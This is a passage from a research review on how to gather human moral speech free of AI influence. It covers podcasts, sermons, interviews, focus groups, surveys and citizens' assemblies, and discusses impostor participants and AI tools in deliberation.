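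Other researchers usually can't listen to the recordings either. Legal restrictions prevent the sharing of recordings used in *Cognitive abilities predict naturalistic speech length in older adults*. The 2023 team published its data and code but withheld identifiable recordings.

A voice diary avoids the bystander problem. *Fabla* describes an app on which people answer researchers' questions aloud and in private, with security designed to meet clinical research rules. A researcher could ask every participant to respond to the same dilemma and give reasons. But participants would know the question before they speak, so they could put it to a chatbot first.

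### Podcasts

Podcasts provide enough recorded speech for a large sample. Yakura and colleagues, who found that words typical of ChatGPT were spreading in speech, drew their sample from a public catalogue of about 4.4 million series. Nobody has measured how much podcast talk is moral. If moral talk occurred at the same rate, in 4.7% of half-minute snippets, collecting 100,000 moral snippets would take about 17,700 hours of audio, or 2.4% of what Yakura and colleagues analysed.

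The main weakness of podcasts is who speaks on them. Hosts choose to broadcast and guests agree to appear, usually because they have something to promote or explain, and both know that strangers are listening. A man who tells his wife that his sister is selfish will probably not say so on a show his sister could find. Podcasts are therefore likely to be a worse source than the EAR for everyday blame, but a better one for the reasons people give for their moral judgments, since a host can ask for them.

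Religious talk is largely absent from this evidence. In a first trial, Yakura and colleagues sampled up to 6,000 podcast episodes per quarter, from 2017 to late 2024, in each of five categories and checked a ten-minute stretch of each episode for at least two speakers and four exchanges. About 41% of science and technology episodes passed, as did roughly 60% to 75% of those in business, education and sports. Only 16.2% of religion and spirituality episodes passed, because most had one speaker. The team left the category out of the main study.

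Dropping religion was sensible for a study of spontaneous conversation, but it removed the category in which people talk most directly about how to live. The test also measured turn-taking rather than spontaneity, so a preacher improvising alone would have failed it. Even at 16.2%, the trial could have contained up to about 31,000 religious episodes with real dialogue, enough for a separate study of moral conversation among believers.

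The large collections of speech from after 2022 covered so far all consist of public talk:

| Collection | Size | Who speaks | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and colleagues' podcasts | 824,634 episodes, 2017 to April 2026 | English-speaking hosts and guests | Built from a public catalogue, so others can draw a similar sample |
| Yakura and colleagues' YouTube talks | 360,445 talks | Academics, often working from a script or notes | Built from videos on YouTube |
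| Anderson and colleagues' podcasts | 1,326 episodes, 22.1 million words | Hosts and guests of 17 science and technology shows | Built from popular podcasts |

Podcast makers normally keep the copyright to their episodes, even when they are free to listen to. A research team may therefore be able to share its episode list and word counts but not its transcripts.

### Sermons

A sermon is moral, spoken and often recorded, but a preacher can draft it with AI beforehand and deliver it without a visible device. Preachers constantly need new material. In Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025), a Lutheran pastor in North Carolina compared the job to preparing a small research paper every week.

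Sermons often address the moral topics a researcher would want to study. Pew Research Center's *What Political Issues Do Americans Hear About in Church?* (2026) reports an April survey of Americans who attend services at least monthly. More of them had recently heard their clergy speak against abortion than in support of abortion rights. Some had also heard clergy discuss military action in Iran.

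Survey estimates of how many clergy use AI vary widely. Barna's *New Research* found that only 13% of 442 US Protestant pastors surveyed in December 2025 used no AI. A Lifeway Research survey described in Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) found that 10% of Protestant pastors were regular users and 32% were experimenting, which leaves more than half doing neither. In Studying Congregations' *Where AI Meets the Holy Spirit* (2026), about two-thirds of roughly 6,000 congregational leaders surveyed in autumn 2025 said their congregation did not use generative AI.

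Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions. Barna counted any use of AI in ministry, including for graphics and email. The congregational survey asked about the congregation, and a leader answering for a whole church may not think of the pastor's private use. Congregation size also matters: in that survey, 79% of congregations with 50 or fewer worshippers reported no use, compared with 24% of those with more than 250.

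Barna found that 24% of preachers used AI to write or edit sermons. ChurchTechToday's *The 2026 State of AI in the Church* (2026) reports that 64% had used it in sermon preparation, up from 43% in 2024. Barna's figure is more useful for judging a collection of sermons, at least those by American Protestants, because it covers the wording itself. Preparation can mean looking up a commentary, and the groups that ran the ChurchTechToday survey of 509 church leaders promote AI to churches, so their respondents were probably keener on it than most.

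Barna's 24% is a share of pastors, not of sermons. The two shares can differ widely, as they did for the Prolific workers who used ChatGPT. A pastor who used AI once to polish an Easter sermon may count the same as one who drafts with it every week. But large churches use AI more, and they are probably more likely to post good recordings online, so a collection gathered from the web could contain a higher share of AI-assisted sermons than a random sample of churches would.

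A church that uses AI heavily for other work may still keep it out of sermons. In the congregational survey, the churches that used AI most were also the most likely to limit its use, and leaders gave sermons as an example. One leader reported that staff and elders used AI a great deal but never for sermons.

A researcher can't remove AI-assisted sermons afterwards, because preachers seldom label them. In the ChurchTechToday survey, 46% of leaders had not told their congregation about AI use in any form. The simplest remedy is to ask each preacher soon, while they still remember how the sermon was written.

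### What religious bodies have ruled

Several religious bodies have taken positions on AI in preaching. In *Audience with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) urged priests in February to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI. He argued that minds, like muscles, weaken without exercise, and that a true homily shares the preacher's own faith, which AI cannot do. The second reason would rule out an AI draft even if the priest agreed with every word, because people come to hear the priest's own experience of faith.

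The Southern Baptist Convention's ethics commission is more permissive. Its guide allows AI to assist a pastor's preparation but not to replace the pastor, according to Christianity Daily's *ERLC Issues Caution Against Reliance on AI in Sermon Preparation*. A sermon that follows a chatbot's outline could be acceptable under that rule. Deseret News (2026) reports an apostle's statement that The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints will not use AI to prepare conference talks, the addresses its leaders give to the whole church.

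None of these statements shows what preachers do. The Latter-day Saint commitment is probably the most useful to a researcher because it covers a small group of speakers under central leadership, whereas the Pope was addressing priests who mostly write alone. Local rules are rare. Barna's *How Church Leaders Are Using AI (And What Concerns Them Most)* found that only 5% of churches had AI guidelines.

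Sermons drafted with AI can still be used to study what churches teach, since the congregation heard them and the preacher endorsed them. Using them to study moral reasoning composed by people requires knowing which parts a person wrote. Older sermons offer a baseline, but any comparison has to account for differences between religious traditions. An earlier Pew Research Center analysis of US sermons found that one call to praise was eight times more likely to be heard in historically black Protestant congregations than elsewhere.

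### Eulogies

Eulogies are harder to judge for AI use than sermons, because surveys of clergy don't cover the relatives and friends who give many of them. They can be rich in moral content. A son speaking at his father's funeral may praise him, forgive him and apologise to him. But the son probably has a few days to write the eulogy, has never written one before and will read it from a page, all of which make a chatbot's help tempting. Until someone measures how often mourners use one, a researcher should treat a eulogy as a scripted text with unknown exposure to AI. The stories people tell over food afterwards are likely to be freer of AI, but recording them would mean asking a grieving family for consent.

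## In-person interviews and focus groups

People give few reasons in everyday talk, so researchers who want to know why people think something is wrong usually have to ask them. In an interview, a researcher asks one person a list of open questions and follows up on the answers. In a focus group, which typically lasts about an hour, a moderator questions several people together, and they respond to one another as well as to the moderator.

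### From the advert to the recording

Suppose a university plans to interview people caring for a seriously ill relative about whether doctors should be allowed to help patients die, and Maureen, the retired nurse, sees the advert.

AI can enter an interview study during recruitment, because applicants can have a chatbot write their reply. *Navigating the Rise of Artificial Intelligence and Imposter Participants* (Quinn, Richards and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK interview study on money worries and serious illness that received hundreds of false expressions of interest written wholly or partly by LLMs. Nobody studies these emails for their moral content, but they affect who gets interviewed.

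Maureen then receives an information sheet, and perhaps the questions too. If the questions arrive three days before the interview, she has time to ask a chatbot for the best arguments on each side. She could also rehearse from a detailed advert. *Beyond the Prank* (2026), which interviewed people who deliberately waste telephone scammers' time, advertised only its broad subject and withheld the exact criteria for taking part so that applicants couldn't tailor their answers. Withholding the questions has a drawback on moral topics, because someone asked about assisted dying without warning may give a first reaction that she would later revise.

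The researchers can also use AI, for example by having an LLM suggest follow-up questions while Maureen is talking. A transcript of such an interview would still show a human asking every question. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), a second interviewer fed each answer to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked one of its suggested questions aloud. According to *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), interviewers in a study of this kind worried about divided attention and missed nonverbal cues. For *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026), 18 experienced interviewers tried live AI suggestions in online interviews. Both projects used simulated interviews, so they show that interviewers can use AI this way, but not that they commonly do.

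Participants in an in-person interview have no text box to paste an answer into, and the interviewer would notice if they read from a phone. An earpiece or smart glasses could still give them AI-written answers, but they would have to wait for each one and then deliver it naturally. Meeting in person also keeps out anyone who is pretending to live nearby. Participants can still prepare answers with AI beforehand or use phrasing they have absorbed from it, and transcription can still change their words.

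Watching participants matters more for keeping AI out of interviews than bringing them to a particular site. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) had 41 students come to a university site to be interviewed by text chat, partly to keep out AI-written answers. But the students used their own devices, and the interviewers sat in an adjacent room and could not see them. Unless somebody else was watching, a student could have opened a chatbot in another window. The risk was probably low, since the reward was lunch at the university canteen, which offers little to professional impostors in other countries.

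### Video, chat and email

Remote interviews differ mainly in how long a participant has to consult a chatbot unseen. By email, a participant has hours to type a reply, so the answers should be about as exposed to AI as typed survey answers. In a text chat, the participant has perhaps a minute. On a video call, a few seconds' delay seems normal, and the participant can read a chatbot's answer from the same screen that shows the interviewer's face.

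Stafford, Preston and Pike (2024), in *Participant Use of Artificial Intelligence in Online Focus Groups*, ran 12 groups over Zoom in May and June 2023 about how hunger and fullness made people feel about their bodies. They encouraged participants to use their microphones, but 42 of the 78 typed at least one answer in the chat box. Stafford and colleagues put the same questions to ChatGPT and flagged nine people whose typed answers were, on average, at least 10% similar to its answers. The score works roughly like this:

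similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other ÷ length of the longer text)

On this measure, an answer one-twentieth as long as ChatGPT's can't score above 5%, whoever wrote it. Long answers can score higher partly because they are long, so the count of nine is a rough guess. But several of the flagged answers read like a chatbot's, including one that begins by explaining that hunger "motivates me to prioritize self-care". Six of the nine people were in the same group, so the average of 12% of participants describes hardly any of the groups well.

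Speaking aloud doesn't rule out AI either. *Why human expertise remains essential in qualitative research*, a trade magazine article by Launey, describes video interviews with people who claimed to be senior technical staff. Some joined with their cameras off, paused for several seconds after each question and then answered thoroughly. When the research director turned their cameras on, most were hunched in dim rooms with a hood or towel partly covering their faces. The moderator exposed one of them by asking an unscripted technical question, and concluded that this participant had been putting the questions to an AI.

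Unscripted questions are less useful for detecting chatbot answers when the topic is moral. If an interviewer asks, "Would you say the same if she were your mother?", a chatbot can supply a plausible answer at once, and no answer is plainly wrong. Asking for details, such as what someone said next or who was in the room, should work better. Researchers at the institute Data & Society had to do something similar when they interviewed people about using chatbots for mental health. The institute's *Chatbots in Disguise* (2025) describes a participant who said he used them "all the time" but could not say how. After nearly 25 minutes, the interviewer told him he would be paid either way, and he admitted that he hardly used them. He said that people like him give ChatGPT the study's advert, ask it to play the sort of person the researchers want, and rehearse its answers. Some, he said, keep the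 answers beside the screen and read them out word for word.

### Counting false participants

These are single cases, and most of the published counts concern false participants rather than AI-written answers. In *Too little, too late*, a study of young adults with migraine, researchers judged two of the three people in one focus group to be impostors. *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media* reports seven suspected impostors in its first two online UK groups. The project described in *Symptom Management Following Radioactive Iodine Treatment in Adults With Thyroid Cancer* attracted 29 impostors when it recruited through Facebook. *Beyond the Prank* began with 146 applicants and ended with 17 valid interviews, although 37 of the others passed the screening but never replied. Its researchers also let in two people they suspected, as a test, and both gave vague, inconsistent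 and oddly delayed answers by telephone.

The typical rate of impostors is hard to infer from such reports, because teams that find impostors have more reason to publish than teams that find none. For *Imposter Participants in Synchronous Qualitative Research*, Husted, Dowrick and colleagues (2025) reviewed work on impostors in live interviews and focus groups and found only 15 articles, 13 of them commentaries or accounts of a single case. An editorial, *A call for action on imposter participants*, says that up to 68% of researchers suspect impostors or fraudulent data in online research, but this figure doesn't measure the share of participants who are impostors.

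Even a few impostors can matter. Rand, McGraw and colleagues (*Impostor Syndrome*, 2025) compared impostors' answers with valid participants' answers and found that including the impostors meaningfully changed the results, in ways that could affect policy.

Removing suspected impostors is risky too, because the evidence is usually circumstantial. *Detecting and Preventing Fraudulent Participation in Qualitative Research* (Harden, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes two US health studies, one of which held 21 focus groups with 101 people. At that study's Los Angeles site, some participants refused to turn on their cameras or showed only a black screen. Others typed answers that matched web pages exactly or looked AI-generated. The team began requiring participants to keep their cameras on and participate fully to receive the $50 gift card. But an honest person may also keep her camera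 off, for example because she is ill or doesn't want strangers to recognise her while she talks about an abortion. *Scammer Participants and AI-Assisted Interviews in Qualitative Health Research* (Kaplan, Garg and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI may also help impostors avoid detection, so strict screening could turn away nervous but honest people and still admit well-rehearsed impostors.

Meeting in person solves much of this problem but narrows the sample in another way. Husted and colleagues note that online research became popular partly because it reaches people researchers otherwise miss. For example, someone caring for a dying husband may have time for an hour on Zoom but not for a trip to the university.

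### When an AI asks the questions

An AI that conducts an interview affects every answer. Anthropic (2025), which makes the chatbot Claude, tested an AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals, who typed their answers for 10 to 15 minutes each. Its researchers gave the system their goals and their hypotheses about each group, then edited the questions it drafted. That December, Anthropic invited Claude users generally to take part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries did so in one week. Claude asked a fixed list of questions and made up its own follow-ups, then sorted the answers into categories and picked out quotations.

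In Anthropic's interviews, Claude asked people about their hopes and fears about AI rather than about right and wrong, but the follow-ups show how an interviewer can shape an answer. Many people began by saying they wanted to be more productive. When Claude asked what that would make possible, they started to talk about time with their families. A worker in Colombia said that AI had let them cook with a parent instead of finishing tasks. Anthropic placed 11% of respondents, or about 8,900 people, in a "time freedom" category. Each person had only one main category, so a single follow-up could decide where someone was counted.

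These people chose their own words and presumably meant them, but Claude's follow-up questions steered what they talked about. When asked what lies behind a wish to answer email faster, few people will say that nothing does, and family is a respectable thing to name. If Claude had asked who else would benefit, more people might have mentioned colleagues or customers. Anthropic treats the later answer as the deeper one, and it may be right. To find out how much the follow-up mattered, it would have to give people different follow-ups at random. Similarly, an interviewer who asks Maureen "What would that protect?" invites her to talk about dignity, while "Who might come under pressure?" invites her to talk about frail patients, though both answers would be her own.

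In an example screen from Guven and colleagues' paper, someone says they first thought about the green transition at about 20. The next question asks what specific event or experience led to it, although the person hadn't mentioned one. Human interviewers steer people too, but a large human project uses many interviewers, whose habits partly cancel out. If each of k interviewers pushes answers in a random direction by a typical amount s, the push that remains in the average is about s/√k. With a typical push of 5 points, 100 interviewers would leave half a point, while one AI interviewer would leave all 5, however many thousands of people take part. The habits of interviewers who share the same training would cancel out less, but they would still vary more than a single model's.

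Guven and colleagues made what they call the first direct comparison of the quality of AI-led and human-led interviews. They randomly assigned students to an AI or to one of two trained but non-expert human interviewers, all using the same chat window and interview guide. The AI could only ask set questions and follow up on the answers. It asked more than twice as many questions per interview as the humans did and elicited about 65% more text in roughly the same time. Answers were about equally specific, although with so few students the experiment could have missed a difference of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Students used the skip button 22 times, all in interviews with the AI. Perhaps people find it easier to refuse a machine, which would be useful if it also made them less likely to say what they think the interviewer wants to hear.

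The AI was a small model running on the researchers' own server, and on the first day it repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview. The team discarded four interviews and revised the system. Larger models should make fewer such mistakes, but they could steer people just as much. Developers have also begun to test AI interviewers on simulated people. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to play the interviewee and compares the results with 15 studies of 450 real participants. Without that comparison, developers could choose questions that work well on a model but not on people.

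Some AI interviewers speak. Park and colleagues used one in 2024 for two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans, from which they built AI agents meant to answer surveys as those people would. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes a system based on theirs that assumes a person has finished after more than four seconds of silence. Someone deciding whether she has forgiven her brother could easily need longer, and a human interviewer can see that she is still thinking. In *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), Tirumala, Jain and colleagues list other weaknesses of voice interviewers, including transcription errors, limited detection of emotion and uneven follow-up questions. Most of them work for a company in the field, so they had little reason to exaggerate these problems.

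### Speaking and typing

Speaking also changes the answer, even when no AI is involved. Gavras and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 2,402 people in a smartphone survey to type or speak their answers to open questions about political attitudes. The answers differed substantially, and the researchers describe the typed ones as intentional and conscious and the spoken ones as intuitive and spontaneous. Speaking is also faster than typing on a phone, so spoken answers tend to be longer. In earlier work, Gavras and Höhne found that sentiment matched people's related attitudes somewhat better in spoken answers than in typed ones.

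A researcher who replaces typed answers with spoken ones to avoid AI collects slightly different data. Asked whether a daughter should report her father for tax fraud, a person might weigh loyalty against honesty when typing, but say "God, no. He's her dad" when speaking. Both answers can reflect the person's true view. But comparing typed answers from 2021 with spoken answers from 2026 could make it look as if people's moral thinking had become more intuitive when only the format had changed.

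Some people won't speak, and those who typed in Stafford and colleagues' groups blamed broken microphones and poor connections, or said they feared that others would recognise their voices. The web survey in *Analyzing Audio Survey Responses*, on trust in the US government, collected 491 spoken answers from a sample of 1,474 and had difficulty recruiting enough people aged 58 and over. The survey may not have asked everyone to speak, so the share who declined could be lower than two-thirds. Unlike in an in-person interview, nobody can see whether a person recording an answer to a web survey is reading it aloud.

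### The respectable answer and the group's answer

An interviewer's presence discourages people from using a chatbot, but it also encourages them to give answers that sound decent. In 2014, Pew Research Center randomly assigned about 3,000 members of its US panel to answer the same questions on the web or by telephone with an interviewer. Among those interviewed by telephone, 62% said gay and lesbian people faced a lot of discrimination, compared with 48% of those who answered on the web. This 14-point gap was among the larger ones; the average over 60 questions was 5.5 points. The experiment doesn't show which answers were sincere, though people have less reason to try to make a good impression when answering on the web. An interviewer in the same room might have a larger effect than one on the telephone.

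These effects are larger than the shift absorption might cause in a population's average view, roughly calculated at 1 to 3 points. A researcher who switches from web forms to interviews to avoid AI could therefore add more distortion than they remove, at least on questions with an obviously respectable answer. If the interviewers behave consistently, the distortion will be similar from year to year, so comparisons over time may still be valid.

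A focus group adds pressure from the other participants. In experiments reported in 1955, the psychologist Richard Crutchfield seated people in separate booths, where lights that he controlled showed them how the others had supposedly answered. One statement was that free speech is a privilege rather than a right, and that a society may suspend it when it feels threatened. Among people who answered without seeing anyone else's response, 19% agreed, compared with 58% of those whose lights showed everyone else agreeing.

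Real focus groups are seldom unanimous, and even one dissenter can make others less likely to conform. In Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines, people gave the group's wrong answer only about a quarter as often when one other person dissented. So the order in which people speak may determine what a moderator hears. If the first three people say that a man who left his sick wife was selfish, the fourth may keep her doubts to herself, but she may speak up if the second person defends him. Moderators can reduce the problem by having everyone write down their view before the discussion starts. They can then also see who changed their mind, or at least who changed what they were willing to say.

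### Whom interviews and surveys represent

Organisers usually fill focus groups by quota. They decide how many women, older people or renters they want, and take whoever agrees until each quota is full. This gives a mixed group, but people who agree to discuss euthanasia with strangers may differ from people of the same age and sex who don't, and a margin of error doesn't account for that difference.

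Conformity also means that a focus group contributes less information than its size suggests. If n people sit in groups of m, and ρ measures how alike the views expressed within a group are (0 for no more alike than chance, 1 for identical), the effective number of independent speakers is:

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Harden and colleagues had 101 participants, with an average of 4.8 per group. If answers within a group had a hypothetical correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the participants would count as about 47 independent people. Even if the organisers had selected them at random, the margin of error on a percentage would be around 14 points. Focus groups are better for finding out which reasons people give than for estimating how many people hold them.

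Large face-to-face surveys collect moral judgements from many more people than in-depth interviews and focus groups do, but they record almost none of those people's words. The World Values Survey and Afrobarometer generally interview at least 1,200 people in each country, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for a simple random sample. They mostly record fixed choices. The World Values Survey, for example, asks people to rate how justifiable euthanasia is from 1 to 10. If a respondent says 7 and explains why it isn't 10, the interviewer enters only the 7.

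Afrobarometer has relied on face-to-face interviews, and the World Values Survey mainly uses them, though it has allowed some countries to use the post or the web. The European Social Survey is phasing them out. According to *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round* (Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece, 2026), the survey used only face-to-face interviews from 2002 to 2018, and then the pandemic led nine countries to let people fill in the questionnaire themselves. The current round, for 2025–26, combines both methods in almost every country. From the next round, in 2027–28, everyone will answer on the web or on paper, as the European Social Survey's *Modes of Data Collection* confirms.

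Switching from face-to-face interviews to self-completion may not make the survey less representative. In *Switching a Face-to-Face Survey to Self-Completion in Germany*, Schanze, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found that response rates were much higher and more even across regions when Germans completed the survey themselves, with only small differences in how closely the sample matched the population. But the survey loses an interviewer who can see who is answering. This matters less for ratings on a ten-point scale than for written explanations, though an AI agent can fill in an entire web questionnaire, and respondents can still copy a chatbot's answers onto a paper one.

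The current round of the European Social Survey offers an unusual chance to measure how interviewers affect answers to moral questions. According to UKRI's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026), half the UK sample gets a traditional interview, and the other half gets a link to the web survey, with a paper version later for those who don't respond. Comparing the two halves' answers to questions about morality would show how much they change when no interviewer is present, provided analysts account for differences between people who respond to a visit and people who respond to a letter. The survey will have no face-to-face half to compare after this round.

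## Citizens' assemblies and other deliberative forums

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lottery. The members spend several days reading about a public question, hearing experts, giving one another reasons for their views in small groups and agreeing on recommendations, whereas a focus group usually lasts about an hour. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, count more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide. Some have dealt with plainly moral questions such as abortion and same-sex marriage.

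A researcher can study the talk at the tables or the written recommendations, and AI is much more likely to have shaped the recommendations.

### From the letter to the vote

In January and February 2025, researchers at the University of Turku and the Finnish Environment Institute ran an assembly on household energy use that used ChatGPT at several stages. *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* (Jäske, Leino and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process.

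The organisers sent letters to 8,000 adults drawn at random from the population register. Only 189 answered, of whom 186 volunteered. Software then picked about 70 of the volunteers by lottery, taking account of age, sex, education, housing and region, and 58 people eventually confirmed. Each received €200 for attending every session and completing the surveys, plus travel and hotel costs. AI could hardly affect what anyone said up to this point, since volunteers only had to fill in a form.

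Participants next received a briefing, part of which ChatGPT had condensed from the government's climate plans. The researchers had asked for 700 to 1,000 words, but its first summaries were about 300 words long and covered the topics rather haphazardly. The researchers reworded their instructions, chose one of the longer versions and added missing details themselves.

An AI briefing on a moral question may also leave out people's experiences. Mowbray, in *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*, asked ChatGPT for briefings on assisted dying. The briefings summarised the ethical and legal considerations helpfully but included no case studies or personal testimony. A reader of such a briefing has less to respond to than someone who has heard a widow describe her husband's last week. A newer model could easily supply stories on request, but it might make them up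 unless the organisers gave it real testimony.

The Finnish assembly met on six days, two on Zoom and four at a Helsinki hotel. Small groups, each with a trained moderator, discussed experts' talks and wrote questions. ChatGPT merged or shortened the questions in two of the three sessions with experts. It didn't moderate the discussions, but participants could have consulted a chatbot at home between meetings.

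AI played its largest role in the drafting. The groups wrote 27 factual claims, which ChatGPT reduced to at most ten. Participants then checked and rewrote these, and voted to include eight in the final statement. ChatGPT also sorted more than 120 draft recommendations by theme, and participants spent the last weekend merging and rewording them. They voted on each recommendation on paper, which left 22, and approved the whole statement unanimously by a show of hands. Jäske and colleagues disclose that ChatGPT also drafted the summary of their report.

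### When ChatGPT chose the questions

The organisers let ChatGPT choose the questions for experts in some sessions but not in others. In the first session, it condensed all the groups' questions into nine. In the second, each group chose its own. In the third, ChatGPT again produced nine questions on energy poverty. For the next topic, energy advice, the moderators had it cut each group's list to two questions, which the group could rank but not reword.

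Participants rated the usefulness of ChatGPT's first set of questions at 7.9 out of 10 after the first session, their own questions at 5.6 after the second, and ChatGPT's later questions at 4.4 after the third. The topics also changed between sessions, and the first session took place online, so the ratings can't isolate the effect of AI.

The questions ChatGPT dropped are better evidence. After the first session, the organisers noticed that it had left out "why" questions that asked for fuller justification and questions that challenged an expert's main message, such as whether Finland had to belong to the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left. On energy advice, it gave almost every group the same questions. By contrast, after the session in which groups wrote their own questions, the experts told the organisers they had been in a tight spot.

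Losing "why" questions matters a good deal to anyone collecting moral expression. Suppose a participant asks, "Why should my mother sit in the cold so that the grid can cope?" and software turns this into a question about how flexible pricing affects vulnerable households. The reworded question would get much the same information, but it would leave out the participant's accusation.

### Chatbots that participants could consult

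Participants in a German assembly could question a chatbot themselves. The University of Wuppertal's *Working for more political participation* (2025) gives two reasons for building it: some people don't dare to ask questions in front of an audience, and the way an expert presents the facts can influence participants' attitudes. The chatbot answers in simple language, using material from the assembly's experts.

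*Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a trial in a mid-sized municipality in North Rhine-Westphalia, where an assembly discussed how to encourage democratic participation. Participants could use the chatbot whenever they liked. Blank's team observed the assembly, surveyed participants before, during and after it, and conducted interviews. The published abstract doesn't report how many people used the chatbot or whether it changed the discussion.

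An older trial better shows how people respond to such answers. For *Questionable devices*, Waller, Moats and colleagues ran day-long workshops in London, Cardiff, Edinburgh and Belfast on ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Each of the eight groups, with about eight people in each, agreed on a question for ChatGPT near the start of the day and discussed a printout of its answer at the end. Seven groups included someone who already used ChatGPT. Most participants treated the chatbot as a way to look things up, and only a small minority questioned the exercise.

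One participant said that reading ChatGPT's answer had made them a lot more positive about carbon removal. Another found it more cheerfully worded than the experts' materials, which had called some methods slow or poorly understood. But the answer was mostly about other methods, so it's hard to know whether its tone or its content made the difference.

In another group, a participant typed the group's question into Snapchat's chatbot on a phone and read the answer aloud. The moderator knew the answer came from a chatbot only because the participant said so. If someone had paraphrased the answer without mentioning the chatbot, the transcript would not have shown its source. Meeting in person therefore does little to prevent people from using chatbots during a discussion if they keep their phones.

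A randomised experiment could separate the effect of AI from other differences between sessions. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, describe one with about 400 Finnish university students in spring 2026. AI helps some groups learn about the topic, helps others combine their viewpoints, and helps a third set with both, while the rest get neither kind of help. The researchers measure participants' knowledge, attitudes, trust and views of the discussion's quality.

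This appears to be the event that Kulha, Leino and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies*, call Student Compass. In April, 470 students met on Zoom in 86 groups for about two hours, and each group wrote three recommendations on the use of AI in their studies. The University of Turku's *Nearly 700 students expressed interest in the Student Compass study* confirms that only some groups had AI support, as the design would require. Kulha and colleagues have published the recommendations and plan to report the effects of AI later. Those effects may not carry over to moral topics, because students who found the AI tool useful might recommend more use of AI, but its usefulness would give them no reason to change their minds about a topic like euthanasia.

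### Table talk and the final text

In table discussions, members choose their words as they speak, interrupt one another and sometimes change their minds mid-sentence. Many people write the final text, often with some help from software, so a researcher can rarely trace a phrase to one person. The text records what enough members could accept, perhaps in words that none of them would have chosen on their own.

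Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, compared the table discussions and final text of a three-day assembly they ran on campus sustainability for 19 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Everyone wore a microphone, and an AI tool turned more than 40 hours of audio into 34 transcripts with 6,300 speaking turns. OpenAI's o3-mini model then found 488 suggestions in the transcripts. The students drafted 29 recommendations, of which 16 reached the 80% support needed to pass.

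The drop from 488 to 16 exaggerates how much the students discarded, since the same idea could come up many times. To find what was missing, the researchers used a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. They examined the 100 suggestions furthest in meaning from any final recommendation. Fifty-four of these proposed something concrete, and among them the researchers found 13 distinct, workable ideas that the students seemed to have overlooked. The other 46 either overlapped with existing recommendations or expressed priorities and values. Those statements of value are the most relevant to research on moral expression, although an assembly can reasonably leave them out of a list of policies.

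The researchers also followed one student's view of whether MIT should sell its investments in fossil fuels. On the first day, the student thought that selling abruptly could harm climate research and support for poorer students. On the second day, the student voted for a recommendation to divest, which passed a preliminary vote. On the third day, the student asked an expert whether MIT could divest to make "more of a statement, honestly, than anything else". The expert replied that fossil fuels were a tiny part of the endowment, and that selling them would be difficult and wouldn't hurt the companies. The student then moved from "agree" to "neutral".

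Six others withdrew their support. Three said they had changed their opinion, and three said they had changed their vote because of the question the assembly had to answer. The recommendation, which by then gave MIT five years to divest, fell below 80% support and came off the list.

The students may have cared about divestment even if the final list suggests otherwise. If all 19 had supported it on the second day, losing seven would still have left 63% in favour. Poole-Dayan and colleagues believe that the student they followed still valued divestment in principle. They may be right, but most of their evidence predates the expert's answer. Afterwards, the student mainly called divestment less of a priority.

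Such transcripts are rare. Poole-Dayan and colleagues organised an assembly partly because they knew of no existing dataset, and the privacy terms of their ethics approval prevent them from releasing the full transcripts. In the Finnish assembly, moderators typed each group's conclusions into a shared spreadsheet. Jäske and colleagues suggest that AI could instead draft recommendations from transcripts, which would avoid gaps in the moderators' notes, but they warn that people might speak less freely if they knew software would analyse the conversation.

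### What France published on the end of life

In December 2022, a French advisory body, the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, opened a citizens' convention on the end of life. The convention's 184 members, chosen by lottery, met over nine long weekends until April 2023. About three-quarters of those voting supported some form of assisted dying.

The council broadcast the plenary sessions and published a final report that gives the arguments of both the majority and the minority. It doesn't appear to have released recordings or transcripts of the small-group discussions. Outsiders can therefore study only the polished reasons in the report and what members were willing to say on camera to the whole convention. This leaves out personal admissions that someone might make only at a table of eight, such as having once hoped her father would die quickly.

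The convention opened nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so chatbots had little time to influence its members, at least in the early sessions. It is a useful baseline for a later assembly on the same question, though the arguments could also change for other reasons, such as the parliamentary debates that followed.

### Supporting reasoning or replacing it

The French report included the minority's arguments, but an AI summary might have omitted them. Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that automated summaries tend to drop uncommon views and make people sound more united than they were. In one hypothetical case, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern its effect on an immigrant neighbourhood, and the software files them under a general heading about community impact or leaves them out.

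Weinberg nevertheless supports using AI in deliberation. AI could let tens of thousands of people take part rather than dozens, translate between them and explain technical documents in plain language. People who can't travel because of a disability or caring duties could also join more easily. Researchers could then hear from people who can't attend a weekend assembly in a hotel, though a machine might translate or summarise their words.

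Chwalisz and colleagues judge each use of AI by whether it strengthens people's ability to deliberate or deliberates for them. In a test they borrow from the scientist David Krakauer, a tool replaces a skill if the skill fades when the tool is taken away. An abacus supports arithmetic skill, because people who have trained on one can still do arithmetic without it.

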